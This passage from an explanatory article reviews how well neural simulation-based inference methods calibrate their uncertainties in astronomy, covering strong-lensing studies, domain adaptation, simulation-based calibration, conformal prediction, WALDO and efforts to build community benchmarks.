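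NPE was clearly better calibrated than the BNN. With 12 parameters, the BNN overestimated both the size of the background galaxy and the concentration of its light for more than 95% of the test lenses. It could return only bell curves, which Poh and colleagues suspect made its output too rigid. Both networks learned from simulations, so the study mainly compares two ways of representing a posterior.

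Good calibration did not make every estimate useful. Two of the parameters describe shear, the extra stretching of the image by other masses near the line of sight. The true shears in the test set were all between −0.05 and 0.05, so guessing zero every time would have been within 0.034 of the true value for 68% of the lenses. The same figure was 0.12 for NPE and 0.08 to 0.09 for the BNN. The likely reason is that the training shears ranged from −0.8 to 0.8, so the training data did not reflect how rare large shears are. Shear is also hard to tell apart from an elongated lens. A wide posterior may be correct for that training set, but an astronomer who expects small shears should train the networks on a narrower range.

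The test values for every parameter came from the middle of the training range, which avoids the problems networks have near the edges. The pendulum networks failed badly outside their training range, and Khullar and colleagues found the largest biases near the edges.

On his slides, Nord describes SBI as more accurate, precise and stable than BNNs. The paper supports "accurate" and "precise" for most parameters, though the BNN's shear errors were smaller. It doesn't show that SBI is more stable. Poh and colleagues retrained the NPE network from three random starts and found modest differences, but they didn't repeat the BNN training because it would have taken too much computing. They left out a comparison with MCMC for the same reason, so the study doesn't show how much precision either network loses compared with a traditional fit.

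While finishing the paper, they found a bug that had made the noise in their images about 1.6 times too low. They did not rerun the experiments, because the lensing signal was usually at least ten times stronger than the noise. That decision may well be right, but the coverage tests could not have revealed the bug, because the test images came from the same faulty code, and a network can pass such tests even if the simulator it was trained on is wrong.

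### Combining thousands of lenses

Cosmologists can learn little about the universe as a whole from a single lens, so they want to combine many. In *Population-level Dark Energy Constraints from Strong Gravitational Lensing using Simulation-Based Inference*, Jarugula, Nord and colleagues (2024) used NRE to estimate *w*, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its density, which is exactly −1 in the standard cosmological model. They trained the network on 640,000 simulated images and checked it on 2,000 more, each with its own value of *w*. The network's error bars had good coverage on those 2,000 images. They then made three sets of 3,000 lenses, with *w* fixed at −1.2, −1.0 and −0.8.

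For independent lenses the ratios multiply, so their logarithms add:

$$\log r(\{x\}\mid w) = \sum_i \log r(x_i \mid w).$$

The combined posterior narrowed around the true value as the number of lenses grew. But the coverage test was on single lenses, and good coverage there does not guarantee good coverage for the combined posterior. If the network's log ratio favours −0.9 over −1.0 by 0.01 too much for every lens, the relative probability for one lens shifts by 1%, too little to notice. Over 3,000 lenses, the error in the log ratio adds up to 30, which shifts the relative probability by a factor of about ten trillion. Three populations are also too few to measure how often the combined intervals contain the true value.

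On his slides, Nord calls the posterior well calibrated but "bi-modal", meaning it has two peaks. The paper doesn't mention a second peak and summarises each posterior by its mean and standard deviation. When a posterior has two peaks, its mean can fall between them, at a value that is unlikely given the data.

The simulations also gave every lens galaxy the same spread of stellar speeds, σ_v = 200 km/s, which astronomers would have to measure in real lenses. All the lenses had the same redshifts, which stand for distance. In these simulations, the Einstein radius is proportional to σ_v² and to the distance from the lens to the background galaxy divided by the distance from us to the background galaxy. Only the distances depend on *w*. With those values, changing *w* from −1.0 to −0.8 shrinks the radius by only about 0.3%, and the whole training range of *w* changes it by about 2%. A 1% error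 in σ_v would also change it by 2%, and if all the lenses shared that error, the estimate of *w* could be badly wrong. Jarugula and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and plan to use more realistic images.

*Strong Lensing Cosmology with Population-level Calibrated Neural Ratio Estimation* (2026) estimates *w* together with the density of matter, a step they had left for later. Without a correction after training, the posteriors were overconfident for single lenses and for populations. The correction widened them, but how well it worked depended on the values of the two parameters. These findings are a good reason not to treat the 2024 coverage result as conclusive for NRE.

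### Training on clean images, testing on noisy ones

Domain adaptation tries to address the differences between simulations and real observations. Swierc, Tamargo-Arizmendi and colleagues (2024), in *Domain-Adaptive Neural Posterior Estimation for Strong Gravitational Lens Analysis*, imitated those differences with two sets of 200,000 simulated lenses. One set had almost no noise and included the true parameter values. The other had DES-like noise, and the network trained on its images without the true values.

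The compressing part of the network turns each image into a short list of numbers, its features. Training then minimises the usual NPE loss on the clean images plus a measure of how far apart the two sets of features are:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{NPE}} + \beta\, L_{\mathrm{MMD}}.$$

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the similarity of features within each set with their similarity across the two sets. It is zero when the features in both sets have the same distribution. To make it small, the network has to rely on features that noise doesn't change much, such as the overall shape of an arc. For each set of 1,000 test images, the table gives half the width of the range that covers 68% of the errors.

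| | Clean images, no adaptation | Clean, with adaptation | Noisy, no adaptation | Noisy, with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein radius (arcsec) | 0.017 | 0.018 | 0.26 | 0.042 |
| Horizontal position (arcsec) | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.19 | 0.076 |
| Lens ellipticity, first component | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.75 | 0.069 |

Adaptation gave the network well-calibrated error bars on the noisy images, where it was otherwise highly overconfident. Swierc and colleagues report that accuracy improved by one to two orders of magnitude, but this refers to the average error, in which overestimates and underestimates cancel. The typical error on a single lens fell by a factor of 2.5 to 11, which is still a large gain.

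Agarwal, Ćiprijanović and Nord (2024), in *Neural network prediction of strong lensing systems with domain adaptation*, ran a similar test with a simpler network that returns only a best estimate of the Einstein radius and a width for its uncertainty. In the run they selected for their main results, adaptation roughly halved the average error on noisy images, from 0.082 to 0.043 arcseconds. The median error over five runs fell by only about a fifth, from 0.059 to 0.046 arcseconds. The adapted network was still slightly overconfident on noisy images, and in some other runs it got stuck predicting zero for either the best estimate or the width.

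### Why alignment does not guarantee the error bars

In the selected run, the adapted network's average error bar was 0.049 arcseconds on clean images and 0.050 on noisy ones, although noisy images contain less information and would be expected to have wider error bars. The part of the network that sets the error bar receives only the features, and it learns from the clean images alone because only those come with true values. If the features have the same distribution for both sets, the average error bar must also be the same. Adaptation roughly doubled the error bars for both sets, apparently by making the network discard details that noise would destroy. This brought them closer to the right size for the noisy images, but the training did not check whether the increase was enough.

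Swierc and colleagues found good calibration on both sets, even though the errors on noisy images were two to four times larger. This is possible only if the features retained some information about the noise, so incomplete alignment may have helped.

MMD also compares whole clouds rather than individual lenses, so the clouds could overlap perfectly even if the features of a noisy lens with a radius of 1.5 arcseconds sat among those of clean lenses with a radius of 2.5. In both studies the clean and noisy lenses had the same range of physical properties, which is the easiest case. If the simulated radii ran evenly from 1 to 3 arcseconds but most real ones were near 1, forcing the clouds together would tend to bias the estimates by spreading the real lenses over the whole range. Astronomers don't know the real distribution in advance, and it is often what they want to measure.

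Ntampaka, Ćiprijanović and colleagues (2025) tried a harder case in *The Importance of Being Adaptable*, which did not involve Nord. They trained networks to estimate the masses of galaxy clusters from one simulation of the universe and tested them on another that treats gas, stars and black holes differently. A standard network improved the results by 17% on the simulation it had learned from, but did 40% worse on the other. A network built for domain adaptation aligned the features of the two simulations, but consistently did worse than a simple formula that relates a cluster's X-ray gas to its mass. These results are probably a better guide to performance on real data than the lens studies, in which only the noise differed.

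### Tests on real images

Neither these lens studies nor the spectra study tested their networks on real observations. The galaxy-merger detector that Nord described at Harvard did run on real survey images, but it classified galaxies rather than measuring them. Khullar and colleagues mention that other groups had already used NPE on real measurements of galaxies' brightness in different colours. In weak lensing, where gravity distorts the images of galaxies only slightly, *Neural Posterior Estimation for Inferring Weak Lensing Shear* (2026) reports good calibration on simulated LSST images with overlapping galaxies, bright stars and detector defects. However, the training and test images came from the same distribution.

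The simulated lenses are also simpler than real ones. Poh, Swierc, Jarugula and their colleagues all left out the lens galaxy's light, as if it had been perfectly subtracted, and gave each lens a smooth, elliptical mass distribution. Real galaxies can have clumps and close neighbours, and subtracting their light leaves residues. Noise is easy to add to a simulator, but a coverage test can't include effects that nobody has thought of.

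Poh and colleagues chose to imitate DES partly because its images are public and astronomers have already fitted many of its lenses with MCMC. They propose to run their networks on those images next and compare the results with the MCMC fits. Agreement would be encouraging, but it would not measure coverage because the true values are unknown. An MCMC fit that assumes the same smooth lens could also be wrong in the same way as the networks.

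## Calibration checks and the problems Nord lists as unsolved

If an MCMC fit cannot supply the true values for real lenses, astronomers need other ways to check a network's error bars. In slides for a May 2025 seminar at Carnegie Mellon University, Nord listed what SBI still lacked: prediction outside the range of the training data, statistical guarantees such as "locally valid credible regions", hierarchical structure, more thorough tests of models, more expressive distributions, and benchmarks. He also wanted researchers to agree on jargon and on how to assess a model.

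### Average and local calibration

Suppose a network gives 80% intervals for the Einstein radii of 1,000 lenses, half of them bright and half faint. The intervals contain the true radius for 95% of the bright lenses and 65% of the faint ones. That makes 475 + 325 = 800 lenses, or 80%, so the network looks perfectly calibrated. But if the errors are normally distributed, the error bars are about 1.5 times too wide for the bright lenses and 27% too narrow for the faint ones. An inverse-variance weighted average would then give the faint lenses about 4.4 times too much weight relative to the bright ones.

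The pendulum networks with constant error bars could pass a calibration plot for the same reason. Chen and colleagues also warned in 2022 that completely unphysical answers can do well on some of the usual calibration scores. For example, if a network returned the whole population's spread of radii for every lens, regardless of the image, its 80% intervals would still contain the true radius 80% of the time. The standard ways of recalibrating a network after training don't ensure local calibration, so their first recommendation was to develop rigorous tests of it.

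The failures may also occur in the cases where the error bars matter most. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage* (2025) gives the example of a disease that is easy to diagnose in 90% of patients. A method that is right only for those patients reaches 90% coverage but is useless for the other 10%.

### Simulation-based calibration

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, introduced the first test that Nord's slides name. It works for any method that can produce samples from a posterior:

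1. Draw a "true" value θ̃ from the prior.
2. Run the simulator with that value to make a data set.
3. Give the data to the method and draw *L* values, θ₁ to θ_L, from the posterior it returns.
4. Count how many of them are smaller than θ̃. This count is the rank, $r = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}[\theta_l < \tilde\theta]$.
5. Repeat many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the posteriors are right, θ̃ is one more draw from the same distribution, so every rank from 0 to *L* is equally likely and the histogram is flat. If the posteriors are too narrow, the true value lands near or beyond their edges too often, and the histogram has a U shape. Posteriors that are too wide produce a hump in the middle. A slope indicates bias. For example, if the estimates are too low, high ranks are too common.

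Talts and colleagues suggest about 20 simulated data sets for each bar of the histogram, so 50 bars would take 1,000 fits. At an hour per lens, MCMC would need about 1,000 hours of computing, while a trained network would need very little, which makes the network easier to check in this way. Aubourg and colleagues make the same point about calibration methods in general, which often take too much computing to run with traditional fitting.

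A flat histogram shows that the computed posteriors agree, on average, with the simulator and the prior. According to Talts and colleagues, it doesn't guarantee that the posterior covers the truth for any single observation, or that the model is rich enough to describe reality. Like the coverage tests on the simulated lenses, this test could not have found the noise bug, and the network that ignores its images would also pass. A researcher could catch that network by ranking a quantity that involves the data, such as the distance between each θ and a rough radius measured from the image, because the true value would be closer to the measured radius than most of the draws. The test also doesn't fix the problems it finds, which is why *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) adds "checking" to the test's name.

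Checking the model itself requires other tests, which Nord calls "pressure points". Talts and colleagues recommend simulating new data from the fitted posterior and comparing them with the real observation. Some physics-based checks also work without true values. Aubourg and colleagues mention B-modes, a swirling pattern that gravitational lensing should barely produce. A strong B-mode signal in a lensing map therefore points to an error, whatever the true masses are.

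### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction leaves the network alone and resizes its intervals. *MD-split+* (2021) describes it as a kind of "wrapper" around a black-box model. The researcher needs *n* calibration examples with known answers that the network did not see in training. For 80% intervals (α = 0.2), the steps are:

1. Choose a score for how badly the network misses, such as $s = |y-\mu|/\sigma$, the error divided by the network's own error bar.
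2. Compute the score for each calibration example and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Find the score *q* at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, rounding up. With 99 examples, this is the 80th smallest.
4. For a new input, keep every answer with a score of at most *q*, which gives the interval μ ± *qσ*.

The guarantee is then

$$P\big(|y_{\text{new}}-\mu_{\text{new}}| \le q\,\sigma_{\text{new}}\big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

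The calibration examples and the new one must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. When the new score is ranked with the 99 old ones, it is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has an 80% chance of being among the lowest 80. This holds even if the network is bad, but a bad network produces large scores and therefore wide intervals.

This guarantee holds only on average over all inputs. *LoBoost* (2026) describes a common local version, in which the researcher divides the inputs into groups without looking at the calibration answers and finds a separate *q* for each group. In the earlier example, separate values for bright and faint lenses would fix the coverage for both. However, each group needs its own calibration examples, and with fewer than 19 the formula gives an infinite 95% interval. Coverage could also still vary within a group.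 *Variational Inference with Coverage Guarantees in Simulation-Based Inference* (2023) applies conformal methods to SBI, and *CP4SBI* (2025) does so with local calibration.

Domain shift breaks the guarantee because simulated calibration examples and real observations are not exchangeable. If the scores on simulated lenses follow a standard bell curve, *q* is about 1.28. If real images then double the network's errors while its error bars stay the same, intervals meant to contain the true value 80% of the time contain it only 48% of the time. More simulations would give a more precise estimate of *q*, but it would still be the wrong value for real images.

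Calibrating on real objects is difficult because astronomers seldom know their true properties. Galaxy redshifts are a partial exception, because they can be measured almost exactly from spectra. Aubourg and colleagues want to check the coverage of redshift estimates against spectra from the DESI survey, which should supply about 18.7 million in the area it shares with LSST. But galaxies with good spectra tend to be brighter than those without, so the two groups are not fully exchangeable.

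Hierarchical structure causes a similar problem. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) gives the example of a medical database with several observations of each patient. In astronomy, the groups might be nights at a telescope. If a researcher calibrates on 1,000 lenses from ten nights, and the errors depend mostly on the night, the data are more informative about those ten nights than about an eleventh. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) derives a hierarchical form of exchangeability that lets conformal methods work with such data.

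The slides cite "Hierarchical Conformal Regions with Validity (Trivedi and Nord, 2025)" as an example of a statistical guarantee, but give no method or results. This work is separate from Trivedi and Nord's 2025 paper on the meaning of uncertainty estimates.

### Coverage for every true value

"Local" can also refer to a particular true value, rather than a kind of input such as bright or faint lenses. For example, a physicist may ask how often the intervals will contain −0.8 if *w* is really −0.8. Even a perfect posterior doesn't guarantee a particular rate. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) explains that Bayesian inference is generally calibrated only on average over the prior, not for any single parameter value.

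*Simulator-Based Inference with WALDO* (Masserano, Dorigo and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a simple case. The prior for θ is a bell curve centred on 0 with variance 2, and a measurement *D* adds noise with variance 1. The correct posterior is centred on 2*D*/3, since the prior pulls the estimate towards 0, and its 95% interval is 2*D*/3 ± 1.60. A short calculation shows that this interval contains the true value 98% of the time if θ is 0, 92% if it is 2 and only 66% if it is 4. The average over the prior is still 95%, because values as extreme as 4 are rare.

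WALDO corrects this by changing how far from the estimate a value may lie before the method rejects it. For one parameter, the distance is

$$\tau(D;\theta_0) = \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}[\theta\mid D]-\theta_0\big)^2}{\mathrm{Var}[\theta\mid D]}.$$

A network trained on one set of simulations estimates the mean and variance. A second model, trained on another set spread evenly over the possible values, estimates the threshold that τ stays below 95% of the time for each θ₀. The confidence region for a real observation consists of every θ₀ for which τ is below its threshold. In the example, the Bayesian interval uses a threshold of 3.84 everywhere, while WALDO's threshold would be about 2.6 at θ = 0 and 8.9 at θ = 4. A third set of simulations is used to check the coverage across the whole range.

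On a standard two-parameter test problem, the network's 95% regions contained the true parameters as little as 0–10% of the time when these lay far from the centre of the prior, while WALDO's regions had the right coverage everywhere. The network was a normalizing flow, so the more expressive distributions on Nord's list would not be enough by themselves to ensure correct coverage. Masserano and colleagues also estimated the energies of muons, heavier relatives of the electron, using 886,716 simulated particles. Ordinary intervals contained the true energy too often at some energies and too rarely at others, while WALDO's had the intended 68.3% coverage and were shorter on average.

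Overconfidence is common in SBI. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) reports, after months of computation, that every technique it tested could produce regions that were too small. Masserano and colleagues had already cited a 2021 paper by Hermans and colleagues for much the same problem. Cosmologists are now running such tests themselves. In *Coverage is not enough*, Alokda (2026) presented frequentist tests of SBI on patterns left over from the early universe, drawn from a paper with Cristiano Porciani and Alexander Eggemeier.

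WALDO's guarantee assumes that the second model has learned the thresholds well and that the simulator is faithful. Coverage holds for each radius separately, so it withstands one kind of domain shift, in which real lenses have a different mix of radii from the simulated ones. If the simulated noise or physics is wrong, however, the thresholds are wrong too. In 2025, *Trustworthy Scientific Inference with Generative Models* presented a related method that reshapes a network's posterior into locally valid regions, including a case in which the training and target data differ.

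### Inputs unlike the training data

At the Harvard ITC colloquium in 2021, Nord stressed that networks always train on "historical data", and he counted simulations as historical because physicists build them from what they already know. The guarantees above don't solve the problem of extrapolation. Calibrating the pendulum networks inside their training range would not have corrected their estimates for higher values of *g*.

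A more modest goal is to recognise unfamiliar inputs. *A Hierarchical Validity-Audit Framework for Neural Mass Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (2026), from neuroscience, does this with a conformal test. It takes the average distance *a* from a real observation to its nearest simulated neighbours, computes the same distance for *n* simulations set aside for the purpose, and calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{simulations with distance} \ge a\}}{1+n}.$$

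If only 4 of 999 simulations are as far from their neighbours as the observation is, *p* is 0.005.

This warning system is sensible but has two limits. Among 100,000 lenses, a cutoff of 0.005 would flag about 500 even if the simulator were perfect. The test would also miss an object that the simulator models incorrectly but that resembles a simulated one. For example, a lens with an unmodelled companion can look like an ordinary lens with stronger shear, in which case *p* could be high and the error bar badly wrong.

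Aubourg and colleagues say that direct tests of SBI on real data remain scarce. They mention inserting simulated objects into real images as one approach. The researcher then knows the right answer, and the noise and neighbouring galaxies are real, but the inserted objects must also be realistic.

### Ad hoc error bars in traditional physics

Traditional physics doesn't always meet Nord's standard either. Chen and colleagues admit that some theory uncertainties have no statistical origin. Particle physicists can't calculate exactly how quarks turn into the particles that reach a detector, so they often run two approximate models and use the difference as the uncertainty. When they cut a calculation short, they vary an arbitrary energy scale in it and see how much the answer changes. Chen and colleagues call this "well-motivated guesswork", and nobody can say that the resulting ranges contain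 the true value 68% of the time.

Networks can make this worse. Suppose the two models give results of 100 and 104, so the physicist quotes an uncertainty of 4. A network trained to ignore the differences between the models might change the results to 101 and 101.5. The quoted uncertainty falls to 0.5, but the real error may be as large as before, because nature need not behave like either model. Chen and colleagues warn that such training may shrink only the ad hoc estimate of the uncertainty. They don't object to it when the uncertainty comes from a calibration measurement, because physicists can then simulate the plausible detector settings and measure the bias at each one.

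Rejecting a network because its error bar includes a theory guess would be inconsistent if a traditional analysis would also include that guess. Aubourg and colleagues say that a wrong model can bias a traditional likelihood fit as severely as SBI, though the fault is harder to diagnose and fix in SBI. This doesn't excuse a network whose intervals fail on its own simulations, which is a separate error that researchers can test for. The objection therefore extends Nord's demand to all methods. Whatever method they use, researchers should show that their computation is calibrated under its stated assumptions, and list the theory guesses separately so that others can revise them. Chen and colleagues' remedy is to understand where the theory errors come from, which would help with or without AI.

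### Benchmarks and a shared vocabulary

In 2021 Nord told the Harvard audience that astronomy needed "really clear benchmark data sets" so that researchers could compare methods on the same problem instead of arguing over whose model was better. He cited GREAT08, a challenge for weak-lensing methods, as a precedent. He said his group was working on benchmarks "a little bit", but that the problem was complicated and easy to make too large.

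Chen and colleagues turned this into recommendations in 2022. They asked physicists, statisticians and AI researchers to create benchmarks for interpretable uncertainty, and funding agencies to support competitions. They also wanted a shared vocabulary within ten years, and uncertainty methods built into standard deep-learning software. Nord still listed benchmarks among the unsolved problems in 2025.

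The group built DeepBench, whose simple simulations give researchers problems with known answers. Those are useful for a benchmark, but researchers also need to agree on the test sets and scores. The dark-energy collaboration for LSST has more realistic material, including the PLAsTiCC and ELAsTiCC challenges for classifying objects that change in brightness, and the simulated sky catalogue CosmoDC2. Aubourg and colleagues propose to develop these into community benchmarks. For large general-purpose networks, they recommend testing uncertainty calibration and performance on data from other times, parts of the sky and surveys. Those tests would be much closer to what Nord asked for than an accuracy contest.

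The collaboration's white paper is good evidence that the demand has spread well beyond Nord's group. Its first recommendation prioritizes research on statistical and systematic uncertainties, the robustness of SBI and the validation of neural posteriors. The evidence isn't entirely independent. Nord is not among the paper's 65 authors, but they include his frequent co-author Aleksandra Ćiprijanović and Nesar Ramachandra, who helped write the 2022 recommendations. The paper's practical advice differs from Nord's "not yet" of 2021, since the collaboration already relies on machine learning and wants to make it dependable while using it.

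There has been less progress on vocabulary. The white paper uses "systematic and statistical uncertainties" in its recommendations and "epistemic" errors in its chapter on inference. Nord's own phrase "locally valid credible regions" could refer to kinds of input or to true parameter values, and each meaning needs a different test.
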